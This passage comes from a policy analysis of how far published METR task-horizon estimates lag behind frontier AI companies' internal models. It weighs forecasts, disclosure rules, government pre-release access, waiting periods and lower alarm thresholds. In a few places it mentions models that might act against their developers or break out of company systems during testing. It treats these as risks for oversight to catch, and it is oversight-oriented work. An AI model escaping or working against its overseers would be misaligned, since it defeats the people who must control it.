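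The January forecast has since proved more accurate than Cotra expected. By 20 November the longest published horizon was 27 hours, close to her median. That doesn't refute her March guess, which was about what agents could do, whereas the January forecast was about what METR would report. At the current pace, horizons take 6.8 months to grow from 27 hours to 100. With the average-day lag of 6.0 months, a published horizon of 27 hours would imply a frontier of about 86 hours. Both of Cotra's numbers could therefore prove roughly right, although METR's move to new tasks makes the comparison imprecise.

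Other forecasters erred mostly by assuming too slow a trend. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that the public, expert forecasters and AI researchers had all expected less. Todd's own extrapolations of the trend to the end of 2026 were also too low.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has so far overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they put it at about 75%. Some of the apparent shortfall in February may have come from results that hadn't yet arrived.

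### How forecasters allow for unreleased models

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind *AI 2027*, predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. It extends METR's trend, which describes public models, and then subtracts the lead that internal models have over them. Its median estimate of that lead is 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from a week to six months.

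That median is nearly a month shorter than the average gap at Anthropic in 2026, but the interval includes all three internal leads used here. Leaving out the publication delay was correct, since a trend plotted by release date doesn't include it. Correcting the median would hardly have changed the forecast, because Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival date in that model ran from 2025 to 2039.

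METR made a larger allowance in its November 2025 projection for OpenAI, starting the projection 60 days before the present. Forecasts that concern only what evaluators will publish, such as Cotra's January forecast, need no such allowance. A prediction market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, counts only models released by 31 August but gives METR two more months to publish. That is nearly twice the recent median delay, yet METR's November update came 20 days after the two months ended.

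AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's new task suite and newly published horizons for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 as reasons for its revised forecasts. The changes it lists do not include a new figure for the internal lead. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. These and other changes brought forward their forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Revisions of a year or more are much larger than any reasonable correction for unreleased models.

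By August, the group gave the most weight to a measure that partly avoids the problem, which is how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They estimated this speedup partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Employees can report on models the public doesn't have, so their answers need little or no correction for the lead of internal models over public ones. But employees may exaggerate, as the forecasters acknowledge.

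### Uncertainty about the danger level

Nobody knows which horizon is dangerous, so one could argue that a few months of lag hardly matter. In April 2025, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half, with an interval from 16 to 4,000 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, Lifland's interval spans 50 months of progress and Jurkovic's spans 29.

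Those estimates are also unstable. In early 2026, Kokotajlo reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That revision alone shifts the estimate by 5.7 months, more than the entire lag in the middle case. In August, he, Lifland and Halstead wrote that it was unclear which finite horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. If Naam is right that horizons converted from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI, the difference shifts the estimate by another 18 months.

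So the objection is correct about the relative sizes, but uncertainty about the danger level can lengthen or shorten the warning, while the lag always shortens it. The next table changes only the danger level, keeping the alarm at 40 hours, the lag at four months and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

| Danger level | Months from 40 hours | Left after the lag | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 3.6 | −0.4 | 111% |
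| 167 hours | 7.4 | 3.4 | 54% |
| 500 hours | 13.1 | 9.1 | 30% |
| 4,000 hours | 23.9 | 19.9 | 17% |

If the danger level is 4,000 hours, the government has more than a year and a half left and the lag makes little difference. With this lag, the government gets no warning if the danger level is below about 86 hours, such as 80 hours, because the frontier becomes dangerous before the alarm goes off.

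Jurkovic's interval gives a rough idea of how likely the alarm is to come too late. The interval is for an 80% horizon, so suppose the alarm is set at an 80% horizon too. Jurkovic used a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which gives about a 20% chance that the danger level is below 40 hours, in which case the alarm would be late even with no lag. With the lag, the alarm is late if the danger level is below 86 hours. The chance of that is about 31%, so the lag raises the risk by about half. With Lifland's interval, the risk is 5% without the lag and 7% with it, because he thought the danger level was probably a horizon of years of work.

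## Ways to shorten the lag or allow for it

Internal use before release makes up 2.1 of the 4.0 months of lag in the middle case, more than publication and late elicitation together. AI companies usually let outside evaluators test a model shortly before release, which can remove the publication delay but not those 2.1 months. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, tested the model on five tasks and published a summary on 22 September, after Anthropic had a chance to edit the text. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already argued that such tests are not enough, because a model can do harm while only its developer's staff are using it.

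### Assessments that don't wait for a release

METR designed its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whole companies, so that it could repeat the exercise at intervals regardless of what they released. This avoids the wait for a release, but the findings take time to publish and then keep ageing until the next assessment. If publication takes $p$ months and assessments come every $T$ months, the average age of the findings is

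$$p + \frac{T}{2}$$

Publication took 2.1 months in the pilot. At that speed, findings from assessments held every six months would be 5.1 months old on average, only slightly less than the 5.3 months for ordinary published horizons in the year to November 2026 (an internal lead of 2.1 months plus an average age of 3.2). Quarterly assessments would reduce the average to 3.6 months. METR tentatively planned its second round for late 2026, about nine months after the first, and that interval would raise the average to 6.6 months.

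An assessment could instead begin whenever a company starts using a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a possible US law under which companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or deploying it internally (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Starting with each new model would avoid the wait for the next scheduled round, but the work would still have to be quick. The pilot took 92 days from start to publication, and at that speed the lag in the middle case would fall only from 4.0 months to 3.7.

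The pilot's terms were also weak because they allowed silent withdrawal and redaction. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It contested few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. Naming the participants at the start would at least let readers see if one withdrew.

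METR's later agreements with Anthropic varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto all of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The terms of the November assessment at least let METR tell readers that evidence was missing, whereas a company could have kept readers from learning about the pilot.

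Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic still won't publish everything these evaluators see, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Amodei wants the law to require this kind of access at every frontier company.

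Such access takes a lot of work. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic alone took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. There may also be little agreement on what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR does have an established way to measure task horizons, although by May 2026 its tasks were too short for the best models.

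### What companies disclose about internal models

A company could also report on its own internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures about models that staff use for sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining the company's computing systems. The disclosures would cover the models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance.

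The disclosures about capabilities are the most directly relevant to the lag. A company would report how its internal models score on benchmarks such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, how those models relate to its public ones, and where their abilities differ. It would also report what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones. In its disclosures about usage, it would say whether agents typically work for seconds, hours or days without a person steering them.

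Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If a company published the scores immediately, the latest public scores would never be more than 90 days old, and most of the internal lead and publication delay would disappear. But someone would still have to convert the scores into horizons, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the best models may be close to the maximum score on these benchmarks.

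Disclosure can harm the company and perhaps everyone else. Competitors could learn about a new training run long before the release. Rivals who learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research might respond by doing the same. To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They would also allow a short delay before companies publish how their models are related, which would bring back a little of the lag.

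Their examples don't include the date staff began using each model. That date would be one of the most useful disclosures for anyone reading a chart of task horizons, because it would show whether the internal lead was growing. Disclosing it would reveal little about how a company trains its models, and Anthropic has already done so for Mythos Preview.

The law requires less than this. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. The summaries go to the state, not the public, and need not include a measure of capability. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice. The code calls for a report on each model that describes how the company has used it and expects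 to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models.

Charnock and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what companies should disclose about internal models or make public. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are mainly about models that companies place on the European market. It is unclear how far the Act covers a model that only its developer uses, a question Pistillo examines in a legal commentary.

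Anthropic's voluntary reports show how much the wording affects what readers learn. In February 2026, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

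Even so, the August report came out within about a month of the date it covered, and METR's review followed about 12 weeks later. A company can report on itself faster than an outsider can check the report, so readers have to choose between recent information and independently reviewed information. Publishing the company's figures first and the review later would give readers both.

### Thirty days of government access

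The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies can give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. If a company's staff have already used a model for $\ell$ days when it goes on sale, the government gets it no earlier than

$$\ell - 30$$

days after they did. With the average lead of about 64 days, that is 34 days. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a comparable model, Fable 5. Thirty days of access to Fable 5 would have begun 75 days into that period. For a model that its developer never plans to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, the 30 days never begin.

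Early access can still help a government that does its own testing. Suppose it gets a model 30 days before release and needs two weeks to measure its horizon. It then has the result 16 days before release, instead of waiting for an evaluator to publish 36 days after release. In the middle case, this cuts the government's lag from 4.0 months to 2.3. If its alarm level is 40 hours and its danger level is 167 hours, it has 5.1 months of warning instead of 3.4. The public benefits only if the government publishes the result.

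This assumes that the company doesn't change its release date. If the company instead postpones the release by 30 days to give the government early access, the government gets the model on the original release date, the public gets it 30 days later, and the internal lead grows from 64 days to 94.

### Making internal research wait

Amodei also proposes that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. It would also give evaluators time to test a model before the company uses it to build its successor, though it wouldn't make companies release anything sooner.

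*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will unilaterally wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment work. Amodei, its CEO, called this delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

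Forecasters expect waiting periods to slow AI progress only modestly. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14 days would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would add only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about four months. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the same AI Futures Project forecasting model as Lifland, so their result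 doesn't independently confirm his.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's offer is far too small. He assumes that six more generations of models would lead to an AI that nobody could stop, so six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. He also criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait until competitors do.

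Patel would keep the waiting period but start it at public release, so no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Brinton would allow companies to use only publicly released models for internal research and development. This rule is stricter than Patel's in that it covers all such work, not only building a successor, but it has no waiting period, so research could begin on the day of release.

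The table shows how each rule would change the amount of warning in the same example, where the frontier takes 7.4 months to go from 40 to 167 hours. It covers only dangers that arise when a company uses a model for AI research, so it counts the lag from the day that use begins. It assumes that the rules don't change release dates or the pace of progress. If they slowed progress, there would be more warning.

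| Rule | Lag in months | Warning in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic's experiment) | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 60-day wait | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 90-day wait | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Public release first (Brinton) | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Public for 90 days first (Patel) | −1.1 | 8.5 |

The lag is negative under Patel's rule because the evaluator normally publishes a model's horizon before the company is allowed to use the model for research. None of these rules helps much with a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists, such as one that could break out of the company's systems during testing.

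The obvious objection to releasing models first is that people could misuse them. Patel would let companies take the time they need to build safeguards, and would count a restricted public version as a release. Under his proposal, for example, Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 for research once Fable 5 had been public for long enough. He also argues that a company that can't control a model well enough to sell it shouldn't trust it to build its successor, because self-improvement requires solving every problem that public release does, and more.

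That last claim is too strong. A model might be trustworthy when honest staff use it and still help a determined stranger make a weapon, in which case keeping it inside the company would reduce the danger. Patel's argument works better for models that might act against their developer's wishes, because staff give them more access and computing power than any customer has.

Releasing a model also helps competitors, which was the reason Field and colleagues heard most often for keeping research-capable models secret. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use it to speed up their own research while American companies wait. Companies could still try to copy the model by training another one on its answers. The rule would also need to give outside evaluators the unrestricted version, because they can't measure AI research ability,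 which matters most here, in a version that refuses research tasks.

Brinton's rule would also remove a source of evidence about safety. Anthropic relied partly on its staff's everyday use of Mythos 5, some of it presumably for research, to decide that the model was not close to replacing researchers. Under a strict rule, the company would have had to rely more on artificial tests.

### Setting the alarm lower

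A government can also leave the lag as it is and act at a lower horizon. To make up for a lag of $L$ months, it divides its alarm level by $2^{L/D}$. If it needs $N$ months to act before the frontier reaches the danger level $K$, the alarm level should be

$$A = K \times 2^{-(N+L)/D}$$

Suppose the danger level is a horizon of 167 hours, the government needs six months to respond, and horizons double every 3.6 months. If published estimates had no lag, the government could wait until one reached 53 hours before starting its response. The table shows how far the lag lowers this 53-hour threshold.

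| Lag | Alarm level | When a published horizon first reached it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 hours | Not by November 2026 |
| 1.4 months (low case) | 40 hours | Not by November 2026 |
| 4.0 months (middle case) | 24 hours | By November 2026 |
| 6.0 months (average day) | 17 hours | By November 2026 |
| 9.6 months (high case) | 8 hours | February 2026 |

In the middle case, the best published horizon is already above the alarm level, so this government should be acting now. If the government took both levels from METR's chart, it could leave out the 0.7 months for late elicitation. The alarm level would then be 28 hours, just above the 27-hour model's horizon.

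A lower alarm is easy to set, but it makes acting too early more likely. If the doubling time were 7 months, a government that acted at a 24-hour horizon would have more than 15 months of warning when it needed only six. Tight restrictions on AI companies for the extra nine months could be expensive. The published horizon could also easily be twice the true one, which would trigger the alarm too early. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap measures, such as commissioning an investigation, and to save expensive ones until the published horizon is longer or other evidence supports it.

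Developers' safety policies have used margins like this. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (which also counts better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to set its early-warning tests low enough that a model wouldn't become dangerous between rounds. A developer needs a smaller margin than the public does because it doesn't have to wait for a release or for anyone to publish. At the current pace, testing every three months requires a 1.8-fold margin.

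Such a margin works only if the company recognises when a model has crossed the threshold. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but Anthropic's public report still put the speedup below 2x.

### Estimating today's frontier

Readers who don't want to wait for METR can estimate a new model's horizon from measures that are available sooner. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Donahue used benchmark scores to estimate its horizon at about 16 hours, a month before METR published a similar figure.

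This removes the publication delay but not the internal lead. Anthropic's staff had already had the model for 42 days (1.4 months). In that time the frontier's horizon would have grown by a factor of $2^{1.4/3.6}$, or about 1.3. A reader on 7 April could therefore have estimated the frontier's horizon at about 21 hours, compared with the longest published horizon of 12 hours.

The conversion from scores to hours is unreliable for models better than any METR has measured. Naam's conversion, for instance, gave an 80% horizon about as long as the 50% horizon METR later measured, so that estimate was probably too high by a factor of four or more. At the current pace, an error of that size equals at least seven months of progress, which is longer than the lag the conversion was supposed to correct.

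Index scores for internal models would be a better basis, because readers could compare them directly with public models' scores instead of guessing the lead. METR's chart of Anthropic's internal snapshots provided such scores once, in November. If each company published its best internal model's score every month, readers would have a figure for the gap in points that was at most a few weeks old, though they would still have to convert it into hours. But the scores would also show competitors how far ahead the company was, and Anthropic has already redacted METR's findings to avoid helping other developers.
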